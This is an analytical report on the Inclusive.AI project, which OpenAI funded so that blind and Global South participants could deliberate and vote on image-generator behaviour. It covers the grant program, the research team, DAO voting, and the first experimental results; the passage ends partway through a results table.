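# Origins, aims and team of Yang Wang's Inclusive.AI project

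## How OpenAI's 2023 grant program came to fund Inclusive.AI

Inclusive.AI is a research project and online platform where people discuss how AI systems should behave and then vote on it. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign started it in 2023 with colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford. They aimed it at people AI developers seldom consult, including people with disabilities and people in the Global South (broadly, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, funded it as one of ten projects in its Democratic Inputs to AI grant program.

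Participants vote on model behavior. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI defined this as the way models respond to users' input, including their tone, personality and response length. Model behavior also includes what a system refuses to do and how it fills the gaps in a vague request, such as whether a picture of "a nurse" shows a woman.

A model like the one behind ChatGPT learns its behavior in two stages, rather than having engineers write it out line by line. It first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, picking up grammar, facts and prejudices. OpenAI described the second stage, fine-tuning, in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). Human reviewers rate possible answers according to the company's guidelines, and the model generalizes from their ratings to requests that nobody foresaw. Some guidelines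 are narrow (do not complete requests for illegal content), while others leave much to judgment (avoid taking a position on controversial topics).

Whoever writes the guidelines therefore has a great deal of power over the result, and in early 2023 OpenAI wrote them. In the same post, the company said that settling every such question alone would break its charter's promise to "avoid undue concentration of power", and it proposed that the public help set both the defaults and the hard limits.

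OpenAI still makes the final decisions about how its models should behave. It publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI gathered the views of about 1,000 people for *Collective alignment* (2025), its staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, and deferred or set aside others. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed paper on Inclusive.AI, starts from this situation, in which technology companies make most such decisions unilaterally and the people affected have no established way to take part.

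The alternative the Illinois researchers had in mind came from cryptocurrency. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes proposals and votes under rules written in software, without a central manager. The software usually runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can quietly alter it, and small programs called smart contracts apply the rules automatically. Members vote with tokens. In *Inclusive.AI*, the team's interim report for OpenAI, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues date the idea to the mid-2010s and acknowledge its problems. The first such organization, an investment fund called The DAO, let its investors vote on which proposals to finance, and hackers soon drained $50 million from it. Where every token carries one vote, members rich enough to buy many tokens can also outvote everyone else.

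Tanusree Sharma and her colleagues liked that such organizations are transparent and have no central party dictating the outcome. Sharma, the doctoral student who led the project with professors Yang Wang and Yun Huang, later gave another reason in Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. Surveys gather opinions, she said, but respondents never get to discuss ideas together or reach a shared decision.

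### The call of 25 May 2023

The grant program grew out of OpenAI's contact with the makers of a different tool, Pol.is. According to Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Colin Megill met seven OpenAI employees, including the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, at the company's San Francisco headquarters in early May 2023. Megill co-founded Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements and software looks for points on which opposing camps agree. On 25 May, Zaremba and six co-authors published the call for proposals.

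In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each, from its nonprofit organization, for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow within the law. It defined such a process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide the outcome by a transparent method. In deliberating, participants come to understand each other's views and may revise their own. The notes to this definition gave applicants a good deal of freedom. A question about a minority might call for a larger share of that minority among the participants, and the possible decision methods included majority voting, elected representatives and random juries, among others.

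Applicants could write their own questions or choose from eight that OpenAI suggested. Some of these covered how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, how it should answer questions about the viewpoints of public figures, and when, if ever, it may give medical, financial or legal advice, or offer emotional support. Others covered whether a model that reads images should identify people's gender, race, emotion or name; what an image generator should draw when someone asks only for "a CEO" or "a nurse"; whether answers about LGBTQ rights or women's rights should change with the local culture; and which kinds of content developers should restrict, and by what criteria. OpenAI limited the program to model behavior because it could alter a model as participants recommended and then test the altered version against the original. It added that advances in the process mattered more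 than the answers.

Reviewers would weigh eight factors: how a team evaluated its own method, its protection against trolls and fake accounts, inclusiveness, the empowerment of minority opinions, moderation, scalability, how usable the results were, and how easily people could understand and trust the process. The empowerment of minority opinions bears most on Inclusive.AI. OpenAI wanted unpopular views to be heard, and it made the much stronger demand that smaller groups have a chance to influence matters of significant concern to them. An ordinary majority vote counts everyone equally, whether they barely care about the question or their daily life depends on the answer.

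In return for the grant, each winner had to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI did not intend the experiments, "at least for now", to be binding for decisions, and it presented them as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute for it.

In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, an independent review of the program, Moats and Ganguly (2025) report an objection from Marci Harris of the organization Pop Vox that a process that binds nobody is by definition not democratic and amounts to market research. The objection is especially strong against Inclusive.AI because the project is modeled on DAOs, which write rules into software partly so that decisions can take effect without a manager's permission. A vote on Inclusive.AI could change an OpenAI model only if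 OpenAI chose to act on it. Still, the company had stated this limit before anyone applied, and few developers would tie a product to an untried prototype.

The call also contained an example that may have steered applicants more than OpenAI intended. It is a mock conversation in which ChatGPT sorts some 348,000 imaginary participants into two camps and helps one of them draft a statement about children that wins 95% agreement. Two days after the call was published, the blogger phain (2023) posted a copy that includes the example, with a Japanese translation, in *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか*. Moats and Ganguly considered almost all of the ten winning projects variations on Pol.is, and thought this example and the demand for scale were the likely cause.

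### Ten teams out of many hundreds

Applicants had a month, until 9 p.m. Pacific time on 24 June. Harvard set its researchers an earlier internal deadline of 16 June (*OpenAI, Inc. Democratic Inputs to AI*, 2023). OpenAI planned to notify the winners on 14 July, which left it less than three weeks to read the applications.

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the grant recipients. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) does not name the committee's members. The call, in phain's copy, lists a three-member advisory committee for applications: Megill, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore, and Aviv Ovadya of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. According to OpenAI, far more than ten teams were qualified, and the committee picked ten that would span a range of backgrounds and approaches. The chosen teams' members came from 12 countries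 and from fields including peace-building and machine learning.

OpenAI and the University of Illinois give different figures for the number of applications and the size of the grant. OpenAI reported nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, a total that Teddy Lee, a product manager there, repeated in the talk OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*, wrote in August 2023 that the company had considered over 800 projects. On either count, roughly one applicant in a hundred succeeded. OpenAI said it awarded each team $100,000, the sum in the call, while the university announced a grant of $110,000 for a one-year project, and neither explained the difference.

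Most of the other nine winners looked for better ways to draw out people's views and condense them into something a developer could use. Their methods included AI-moderated video calls, chatbot conversations about values, collections of worked cases, and mathematical guarantees of fair representation. One of the nine, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform to pay African artists for contributing their work to train AI models.

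According to Moats and Ganguly, Inclusive.AI was the only project that specifically targeted groups who might not get enough attention in a representative sample. Ubuntu-AI is arguably a partial exception, since it also served a particular community, but it dealt more with payment and ownership than with rules for model behavior. Wang's Illinois team also planned an experiment that would run several voting arrangements side by side and compare them, while most teams appeared to be designing one procedure for everybody.

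The proposal's original title was "Inclusive AI: A ChatGPT Plugin and DAO for Engaging Vulnerable Groups in AI". The team planned to run DAO-style decisions through a plugin, an extension that worked inside ChatGPT. The project was later renamed "Inclusive.AI: Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI". The online repository for the teams' code uses the later title (OpenAI, 2023), but the project's folder there has a name close to the original, with "marginalized groups" in place of "vulnerable groups". The later title omits "plugin", which fits the fact that the team built its own website for the experiment.

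OpenAI has not published the committee's reasons for choosing this proposal, but it clearly fit the call. *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, explains that the team took up the suggested question about images of "a CEO", "a doctor" or "a nurse" because the issue has a direct and foreseeable impact on the groups it hoped to reach. Recruiting those groups served the call's inclusiveness factor and used the freedom it gave applicants to assign minorities a larger share of the seats. Quadratic voting, one of the methods on the team's list, reduces the advantage of people who hold many tokens and lets a minority press the issues it cares about most, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for under minority opinions. The whole procedure ran online, as the call preferred, and comparing voting methods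 produces knowledge about the process whatever the participants decide.

The project matched OpenAI's request less closely in other respects. A sample of underserved people is not broadly representative in the statistical sense, although Moats and Ganguly argue that including them corrects a gap in political representation. OpenAI had also asked for defenses against fake accounts. DAOs are a doubtful model for these because, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, DAO designers still struggle with Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many voters.

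### Demo Day

In September 2023 the teams gathered at OpenAI to present their work to one another, to the company's staff and to researchers from universities and other AI laboratories. A partial transcript is in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023). Ovadya, whom the host introduced as one of the program's advisers, explained the "process cards" that every team had to fill in, which are standard descriptions of a method's inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria. A company could use the cards to judge where a method might fit into its own decisions, and one team could use them to borrow a component from another.

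Wang and Sharma, speaking for Inclusive.AI, traced the project to their earlier work with people with disabilities, young people and people from the Global South. They said its main contribution would be developing and evaluating voting arrangements that better engage such groups. They had chosen two voting methods for the first phase. Adding more would have raised the number of experimental conditions to 16, too many for the schedule.

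The team wanted to find out whether existing blockchain tools had any value in governing AI, and did not promise new technology. They could not yet say whether the tools did, because they had not yet run the large-scale study. They had a few weeks to do so before the public report was due on 20 October.

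## The researchers from Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford

Nine people signed the interim report the team wrote that autumn. Five were at Illinois (Tanusree Sharma, Jongwon Park, Yiren Liu, Yun Huang and Yang Wang), two at Berkeley (Yujin Kwon and Dawn Song) and two at Stanford (Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock). Sharma is listed first and Wang last. In this field, the first author usually did most of the work and the last usually heads the lab.

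Other evidence fits that reading. When the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced the grant, it named Wang and Huang as the project's leaders and added that Sharma was also leading it, as a critical part of her dissertation. Wang was her doctoral adviser, according to the biography she supplied for a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. According to a later funding application, she led the development of the platform's first version. The interim report is written as "we" except for a slip where it refers to "my technology deployment". Park was a computer science undergraduate. The announcement does not mention Yiren Liu, who had joined by the time of the interim report.

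The public accounts list the Berkeley and Stanford members' research fields but not their tasks, so their part in the work must mostly be inferred.

Wang's field is usable privacy and security, the study of how people cope with things like passwords, permissions and warnings. Since at least 2017 he has given talks on "inclusive" privacy and security, meaning protections that also work for people whom designers tend to overlook. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Yang Wang* lists publications including two from 2023, one on email warnings for people with visual impairments and one on targeted advertising in Bangladesh and India. His lab therefore had experience with both populations that Inclusive.AI's first experiment recruited. Wang is now a full professor at the school and directs its master's program in information management. Huang, an associate professor there,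 studies crowdsourcing and how people work with AI.

The Berkeley researchers, Song and Kwon, brought knowledge of blockchains. Song, a professor, co-directed the university's Center on Responsible Decentralized Intelligence at the time of the grant. Kwon is almost certainly the Yujin Potter of the team's later papers, based on a matching first name, university and specialism. ACTION, a cybersecurity research institute, describes Potter as a Berkeley postdoctoral researcher who works on blockchains, game theory and AI alignment, and who planned to move to the AI industry.

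The Stanford members came from the university's Social Media Lab, which Hancock founded and where Sunny Liu was associate director. Hancock studies communication that involves AI. Liu designs and tests ways to teach digital skills to older adults, adolescents and rural residents. Her experience suited the original plan, which included teenagers and older people, better than the experiment the team eventually ran.

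Short descriptions of the project often leave out Stanford. Moats and Ganguly credit only the University of Illinois. Penn State names Stanford and also counts OpenAI among the collaborators, although nobody from the company signed the interim report.

### The study of ten DAOs

In April 2023, the month before OpenAI's call, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues published *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, which asked whether DAOs are as decentralized and autonomous as their name suggests. Four of the seven authors (Sharma, Kwon, Song and Wang) later worked on Inclusive.AI.

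The researchers picked ten DAOs founded between 2019 and 2022, among them an investment fund with $1.6 billion in its treasury, a video network and a sports group. They first interviewed people who run or belong to DAOs, both individually (ten people according to the paper's introduction, eight according to its methods section) and in two group sessions. Then they collected the DAOs' voting records and mapped who votes with whom, drawing each account as a point and joining two accounts with a line if they voted the same way on the same proposal. An algorithm takes random walks along the lines and groups points that the walks tend to stay among into clusters of similar voters.

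The researchers compared these clusters with the number of tokens each account held. If the largest holders, called "whales" in cryptocurrency slang, vote like one another and unlike everybody else, small holders have little say.

Compound, which runs a lending service, was the most detailed case. About 206,000 accounts held its tokens, but an average proposal drew only 78 votes. Of the 2,482 accounts on the voting map, 32 were whales, while about nine in ten individual users had less than a quarter of a token. Making a proposal required 25,000 tokens. Companies tended to vote differently from ordinary users, and nonprofit organizations tended to vote with them.

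Compound was one of four DAOs in which voting split by token wealth. Decentralization got worse over time in Compound and two others, but improved in Proof of Humanity, where each person has one vote. The interviews suggested that whales also influence how others vote. One interviewee had noticed that many people follow the early whales' votes without reading the proposal, and admitted not wanting to oppose a proposal for fear of losing reputation.

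I would trust the description of Compound more than the comparison between DAOs.

The contrast with one-person-one-vote depends largely on Proof of Humanity, since two of the other DAOs that the authors found more equal had only 14 and 15 voters on the map. Accounts may also vote alike because they agree. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences says this earlier work covered more than 100 DAOs, but the paper covers ten.

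Inclusive.AI's later experiment reproduced a problem from the study under controlled conditions. In one arm, a fifth of the participants received four fifths of the voting tokens as "early adopters", effectively making them whales. Compound and Proof of Humanity differ in purpose, membership and other ways besides their voting rules. The team randomly assigned people to equal or unequal shares, so it could examine the effect of the shares separately from such differences.

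The paper also makes the project's dependence on OpenAI look less unusual. Five of the ten DAOs held their votes off the blockchain, often on a platform called Snapshot, which counts votes but cannot carry out the result, so a few people with the necessary keys have to do it. Inclusive.AI also used Snapshot, but OpenAI had promised only to listen, whereas a DAO's operators are supposed to act for its members.

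### Private images from blind contributors

The other line of work began with a privacy problem. Blind people who photograph their surroundings to get descriptions of them may capture a bank card or a letter without knowing it. *Novel Algorithms and Tools for Empowering People Who Are Blind*, a poster on the research project, lists 19 types of private information that earlier researchers had found in such pictures. Software could warn the photographer, but developers need example pictures to train it, and pictures showing real private information should not be published.

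Sharma, Stangl and colleagues used props to get around this in *Disability-first design and creation of a dataset showing private visual information*, presented in 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In *Safeguarding Private Visual Information*, Stangl describes the plan to send 30 blind participants 15 objects standing in for things that blind people consider private, with instructions in braille and by QR code. Participants would use an accessible app to photograph and film each prop in the foreground and in the background. The researchers would then check that the pictures contained no real private information before labeling and releasing them.

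The main results were the dataset and a method for making one in which blind people take the pictures as well as supply the problem. In the Max Planck talk, Sharma presented the dataset and Inclusive.AI as two responses to the complaint that developers decide how AI behaves with little transparency. The dataset let blind people contribute to what a system learns from, and Inclusive.AI was meant to let them influence what it does.

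In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues conclude from research on creating datasets that people contribute best when they understand a study's purpose and know what tangible result to expect, so the team explained both at the start. They also cite a case in which privacy conflicted with access. Be My AI, an image-description service built on OpenAI's technology, did not describe pictures with people in them. Blind users protested this privacy rule, which had been made without them and took away something they relied on.

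### What the leaders have said about who should shape AI

Sharma has spoken about this most often, mainly in terms of power. On 6 December 2023, she presented her and her colleagues' work at the Metagovernance Seminar, an online series on how internet communities govern themselves, and called for "distribution of power through technology in a democratic manner". She wanted underserved groups to contribute to AI and help design it. In Penn State's 2026 article she was blunter, describing current efforts to align or govern AI as "largely top-down, controlled by big tech corporations and institutions". She said a system like Inclusive.AI should reflect broad public opinion while still protecting minority views on sensitive issues. She did not say in the article which should take priority when the two conflict, although any real voting rule has to settle that question.

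In the 2023 announcement, Huang said that tools like ChatGPT could help "empower diverse voices" and that the team hoped to develop AI using "feedback from every corner of our society". This is a more modest aim than Sharma's, because feedback informs whoever makes the decision without limiting what they can do, as a share of the power would. OpenAI's terms provided only for feedback.

Wang has few recorded views on the project. In the same announcement, he said that DAOs allow for more transparent, autonomous and democratic processes, a rather optimistic summary from a co-author of the study of ten DAOs. The rest of his remarks described the experimental conditions. In *Towards Ethical AI*, the abstract of a talk from 2025 or later, he calls Inclusive.AI a "novel socio-technical infrastructure" for engaging marginalized groups and describes its results as promising. He does not say in either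 place how much authority those groups should have. Moats and Ganguly might have got him to say more, but his team was not among the six they heard from.

The other half of the talk was about teenagers. Wang's lab had worked with high school teachers and students on lessons in AI ethics, and then compiled more than 80 types of risk that AI poses to young people. The University of Illinois page *Yang Wang* lists his recent focus as AI governance and AI safety, particularly for at-risk users.

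### After the grant

The team began looking for more money about a month after the interim report was due. On 22 November 2023 it applied to Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform with roots in cryptocurrency, to fund a second phase. The application, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* (2023), went to a funding round for governance research and is marked "approved".

Only Sharma and Wang remained from the original nine. Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* lists two new members, both from the University of Illinois Chicago: Joel Miller, a doctoral student who had worked on the theory of plural quadratic voting with Glen Weyl at Microsoft Research, and Chris Kanich, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness and security.

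The plan centered on Miller's specialty, quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same option requires more tokens than the last. The plural version also accounts for who the supporters are, favoring proposals that appeal to different kinds of people over those backed by one close-knit group. The team wanted to test whether this improves decisions about AI, including among people who already know each other and may vote partly for their friends' benefit.

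The other plans addressed weaknesses of the first phase. Users would report unexpected AI behavior they had experienced and discuss remedies in public, instead of all considering a topic the researchers had chosen. To stop one person from voting through multiple accounts, the platform would add "proof of personhood", a cryptographic check that each account belongs to a different person, which could be done without revealing that person's identity.

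Gitcoin's page shows $38.77 in crowdfunding from "0 people". The figure may leave out matching funds, which Gitcoin rounds often add to small donations, but it does not suggest wide support.

After the application, Sharma, Potter and colleagues used the platform in another study, for deliberation about politically sensitive videos. The authors again included Huang and Song, along with Wang and Zachary Kilhoffer of Illinois, but nobody from Stanford. By then Sharma had moved to Pennsylvania State University, where she is an assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology.

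Because Sharma had moved to Penn State, the university attributed the peer-reviewed account of the original experiment to a "Penn State-led research team" when it came out in 2026. That fairly describes the lead author's current post, but the grant went to Illinois, where she did the work.

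## Whom the project wanted to include and how they would decide

The team's argument for the platform starts from the harms of AI, which Sharma and colleagues divide into two kinds in their 2026 paper. Allocative harms deprive a group of opportunities or resources, while representational harms stereotype or stigmatize it, as when an image generator draws every nurse as a woman. Both kinds affect some people more than others. People with disabilities are often among the first to adopt AI tools, so they are among the first to encounter problems the designers overlooked.

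The usual remedy is to ask people what they want through interviews, surveys and focus groups. The team objects that researchers ask only once, while the models keep changing, and that nobody has to settle the disagreements among the answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude that underserved groups need an ongoing way to discuss model behavior with one another and then vote on it.

The argument supports hearing from these groups more strongly than it supports having them vote. A developer could fix many biases without a vote by testing its products on more kinds of people. Voting becomes useful when the affected people disagree among themselves, or when their wishes conflict with the developer's. The demand for continuity also went well beyond what the team could deliver in its first few months, when each participant attended a single session of about an hour.

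### The Be My Eyes example

The team's main example was recent when the team wrote the interim report. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, spent much of 2023 testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs. By September, about 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

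Then the software stopped describing people. At first it blurred faces, a change also covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. In mid-September it began refusing any picture with a face in it, as Redmond, who writes for an Irish sight-loss charity, found when he and his colleagues tried it. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), a statement of 18 September, attributed the missing descriptions to OpenAI's privacy concerns. Without the descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking for descriptions of faces, not the names of strangers.

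Sharma and colleagues present this as a change made without users' feedback, and suggest that a structured vote could have shown what users wanted and how strongly. The criticism about feedback is a little unfair, because a week after the statement OpenAI acknowledged that testers had repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, and announced that it was designing a way to provide them without identifying anyone by name. Protest also seems to have worked, since the descriptions came back the morning after the statement, although Redmond could not get the chief executive of Be My Eyes to explain why. But blind users had no say before the change, and no assurance that it would not happen again.

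The example is harder to settle than the team acknowledges, because the people in the photographs also have an interest in the outcome, and a vote among blind users would leave them out. Redmond knew of the app calling someone's hair messy and giving a person's name without being asked. He compared the dispute to one with a taxi driver who objects to a guide dog. Society decided long ago that the blind passenger's right comes first in that case, but he thought it had not yet decided about faces.

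### From five groups to two

When the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced the grant in August 2023, it listed five groups the team would work with: people with disabilities, people of color, people from the Global South, teenagers and older adults. The school's project page omits older adults. By December, the abstract of a seminar talk on Sharma and colleagues' work mentioned only people with disabilities and people from the Global South.

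The experiment included an even narrower range of people. The team recruited blind people living in the United States and people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Participants had to be at least 18, which excluded most teenagers, and more than three quarters were under 35. Many were people of color, but the team did not recruit people of color as a separate group. The team called this the first phase in its interim report, so it may have meant to include the other groups later.

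Participants also had to be using a generative AI tool already, and the team recruited them through its own contacts, its Facebook page and direct messages. This was a sensible way to find people who could judge an image generator within an hour, but a poor way to find those who had been put off by AI or had no contact with it, who may be the most underserved.

Blind Americans and people from the Global South took part in separate rounds. As far as the published accounts show, the two groups never discussed the question with each other or voted together, so they did not have to settle any differences.

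The promised ChatGPT plugin became a separate web application. A plugin could have reached people when ChatGPT gave them an answer they disliked. Participants instead visited a website to consider a picture the researchers had picked. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues return to something like the original plan by proposing a "Challenge this Response" button inside products such as ChatGPT. The button would let users flag an answer, discuss it with others and vote on how to improve the model.

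### From the chatbot to the ballot

Participants signed up by email. An outside service created a blockchain wallet for each of them, so they did not need to know anything about cryptocurrency.

A chatbot then showed them a picture that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "a nurse helping a CEO". The prompt doesn't specify either person's gender, but image models tend to show a female nurse and a male CEO. The chatbot asked whether the participant would want the picture presented differently (yes, no or maybe), then asked follow-up questions meant to make vague preferences clearer.

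Next, participants discussed the topic with each other in a forum, which had a separate section for each version of the experiment. The team used a pilot with 56 people to prepare suggested topics for anyone who did not know how to begin. The chatbot talked to participants individually. Moats and Ganguly describe a chatbot moderating the group discussions, but this appears to be a mistake, since Sharma and colleagues list an AI facilitator among their ideas for improving the forum.

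Finally, participants spent voting tokens on a proposal titled "Update Current AI Model". It had four options:

1. Keep the current model unchanged.
2. Draw on additional information about the user.
3. Track users' preferences and apply them.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

A system that used additional information or tracked preferences would presumably tailor its pictures to the person asking. Flags or tags would presumably let users specify details such as a nurse's gender in their requests.

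These options do not fit the question very well. The team had taken up OpenAI's question of how a model should balance diverse and uniform pictures when a request specifies neither. Participants could not vote for a varied mix of nurses by default, or for several pictures to choose from, although some asked for that in the discussions. Every option except leaving the model unchanged seems to let different users get different pictures, which avoids much of the need for a shared rule.

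The researchers wrote the proposal themselves. In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues explain that they reserved proposals in this round for "AI actors", meaning those who develop AI, and the team played that role. Elsewhere in the report, however, they write that everyone could propose. They say they derived the options from participants' conversations with the chatbot and with each other. Since participants discussed the topic and voted within about an hour, the options probably came from earlier conversations, perhaps those in the pilot. Participants therefore had little chance to add an option they thought was missing.

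The team's two descriptions of the project differ on what it recorded on a blockchain. According to the interim report, smart contracts tracked each person's tokens, while participants voted off the blockchain, through Snapshot, using digitally signed messages. The signature proves which account cast a vote. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues write that they recorded votes and proposals on the blockchain and moved only the discussion off it. The interim report is probably more reliable because it is more specific about the software. In both descriptions, the researchers issued all the tokens, and participants had to accept the shares they were given.

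### Two ways of counting and two ways of sharing tokens

The team compared two voting methods. In weighted voting, participants divide their tokens among the options as they like, and every token counts as one vote. The team's papers often call this "ranked" voting, which is misleading because nobody has to put the options in order. In quadratic voting, the number of votes a participant gives an option is the square root of the tokens they spend on it, so four tokens give two votes and nine give three.

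The team combined each method with two distributions of tokens. Either everyone received the same number, or 20% of the participants received 80% of the tokens. This made four conditions, and each participant experienced only one.

Suppose ten people share 1,000 tokens, with two holding 400 each and the other eight holding 25 each. The two put all their tokens on one option, and the eight put all theirs on another. Under weighted voting, the two win by 800 votes to 200. Under quadratic voting, each of the two has 20 votes (the square root of 400) and each of the eight has 5 (the square root of 25), so the two groups tie at 40 votes each. The table compares this with an equal distribution, in which each person holds 100 tokens.

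| Votes for the two people's option and the eight people's option | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distribution | 200 to 800 | 20 to 80 |
| 20/80 distribution | 800 to 200 | 40 to 40 |

The tie does not depend on the number of people or tokens in the example. Under a 20/80 distribution, a large holder has 16 times as many tokens as a small one. Taking the square root reduces this to four times as many votes, and there are four small holders for every large one, so the two groups have equal votes.

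Sharma and colleagues chose quadratic voting because it is meant to give minorities more influence. It does this best when people vote on many issues, since they can save tokens on those they hardly care about, but Inclusive.AI's participants had only one ballot. When everyone has the same number of tokens for a single ballot, quadratic voting gives strong feelings less effect than weighted voting does.

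For example, suppose all ten people again have 100 tokens. The two who care a great deal put everything on one option, while the eight who are indifferent spread their tokens evenly over all four. Under weighted voting, the two people's option gets 400 votes and each of the others gets 200. Under quadratic voting, it gets 60 and each of the others gets 40. It still wins, but with one and a half times as many votes as each of the others instead of twice as many. In this experiment, quadratic voting could protect people against large holders much better than it could help a minority with strong views.

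Quadratic voting also gives large token holders a reason to cheat. Someone with 400 tokens has 20 votes, but could get 80 by splitting the tokens equally among 16 fake accounts. In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues also warn that a black market in votes is hard to suppress. They suggest checking voters' identity, for example through biometrics or physical documents. Such checks would make cheating harder but could deter some of the people the project wants to include, especially where taking a political position is risky.

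### Who should hold more tokens?

The team has given two different reasons for the 20/80 distribution. In the 2023 announcement from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, Wang said that a small group of users would get most of the voting power "based on early adoption", and the rest would share the remainder equally. The team kept the "early adopters" label in both accounts of the experiment. On this reading, the condition imitates DAOs where early members hold most of the tokens.

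In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues also present unequal power as a way to strengthen minorities. They argue that if power is shared equally, the majority might overshadow a minority's opinions. It could therefore make sense to give some people more power, especially over features that mainly benefit an underserved group, such as tools for people with visual impairments. The principle is reasonable. Many would accept, for example, that blind people's votes on whether an app should describe faces to them should count for more than the votes of sighted people who will never use the feature.

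But the experiment could not test that principle. Extra tokens strengthen a minority only if its members receive them, and everyone in a given round belonged to the same underserved group. A blind participant with many tokens could outvote only other blind participants. Rewarding early adoption cannot favor blind people over others when all the voters are blind. In a mixed group, it would also reward the many early adopters who are not underserved, even if, as the team might argue, people with disabilities are often early adopters of AI.

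The two reasons also call for different voting methods. Quadratic voting is a remedy if large holdings are a danger, and Sharma and colleagues recommend it as a defense against "whales". But if the holdings are meant to protect a minority, it removes much of that protection. In the example, the two people's 800 to 200 victory would become a tie. The 20/80 condition is therefore best understood as a test of how people respond when a few members hold most of the power.

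### A vote that binds nobody

Moats and Ganguly single out Inclusive.AI for targeting underserved groups and credit it with testing different voting methods on them. They did not interview the team, so their assessment is based on its written work.

Marci Harris's objection in their review, that a process which binds nobody is not democratic, is a serious problem for the team's argument against surveys. If the developer is free to ignore the result of a ballot, then the ballot, like a survey, only gives it another opinion, although a better considered one because the participants have heard one another first.

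Harris's definition may be too strict, since governments sometimes hold advisory referendums that most people would call democratic. But a government that ignores the result may lose the next election. Inclusive.AI's participants had no comparable power over OpenAI, so "consultation" describes their role more accurately than "governance".

OpenAI had not promised more. In its call, it described the experiments as "democratic-in-spirit" stepping stones and hoped that the tools could inform later decisions more directly. It also listed "participation washing" among the dangers that applicants should address, a term Moats and Ganguly explain as the use of narrow forms of participation to stave off meaningful regulation. After the pilots, OpenAI called it essential to involve the public in deciding how AI should behave. Rappler, a news organization that led one of the other winning teams, reported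 that the company planned to design systems that "incorporate public inputs". More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has described its collective alignment work as a public feedback mechanism, which is a fair description because the company still makes the decision.

The team came closest to replying in 2026, when Sharma told Penn State that the process encourages discussion, compromise and understanding "rather than forcing everyone to agree". In the paper, Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that deliberative democracy puts the quality of the process before its outcome. This is a good defense of deliberation, because people can learn from one another even if nobody acts on their vote. But Harris's objection is about power, which better discussion does not give participants. On its project page at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, the team states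 its broader goal more modestly as informing AI developers, researchers and practitioners, which a non-binding vote can do.

Moats and Ganguly also criticize the teams for asking participants for solutions before finding out what problems they had. In their own small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, they expected complaints about cultural stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers. The teachers were more worried that ChatGPT would produce similar quiz questions across the country and that students would learn to predict them.

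The same could have happened with Inclusive.AI, since the team took its question from OpenAI's list. Blind people had just protested that an AI system would not describe the people in their own photographs. The team knew about the protest but still asked its blind participants to vote on how an image generator should depict a nurse.

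## What the experiments found and what became of the results

The team put the question about the nurse and the CEO to two groups in the autumn of 2023. The first round had 102 participants from the Global South, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. The platform randomly assigned each person to one of the four combinations of voting method and token distribution. Each combination had 24 to 27 people in the first round and 18 to 20 in the second.

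These figures come from the 2026 paper, in which Sharma and colleagues count 177 participants. Their interim report gave 183, with 81 in the second round. The team has not explained why the later count leaves out six blind participants. The abstract of their December 2023 seminar gives 235, which may include people from the pilot. Even that is less than half of the 500 participants OpenAI had asked for.

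The description of the participants matches none of these totals. Its percentages fit a group of 184 (111 men out of 184 gives the published 60.33%). The 2026 paper repeats the interim report's percentages to two decimal places, although the sample had shrunk by six. Half the participants reportedly came from the Global South, but 102 out of 177 is 58%. These slips do not change the voting results, but they are a reason to read the other numbers carefully.

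Nearly three quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and about half used AI tools almost every day. The team recruited them partly through its own contacts. In its January 2024 review of the grant program, OpenAI noted that some teams' online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behave. The same may be true of Inclusive.AI's participants.

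### How people spent their tokens

The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave each option.

| Round and condition | Keep the model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
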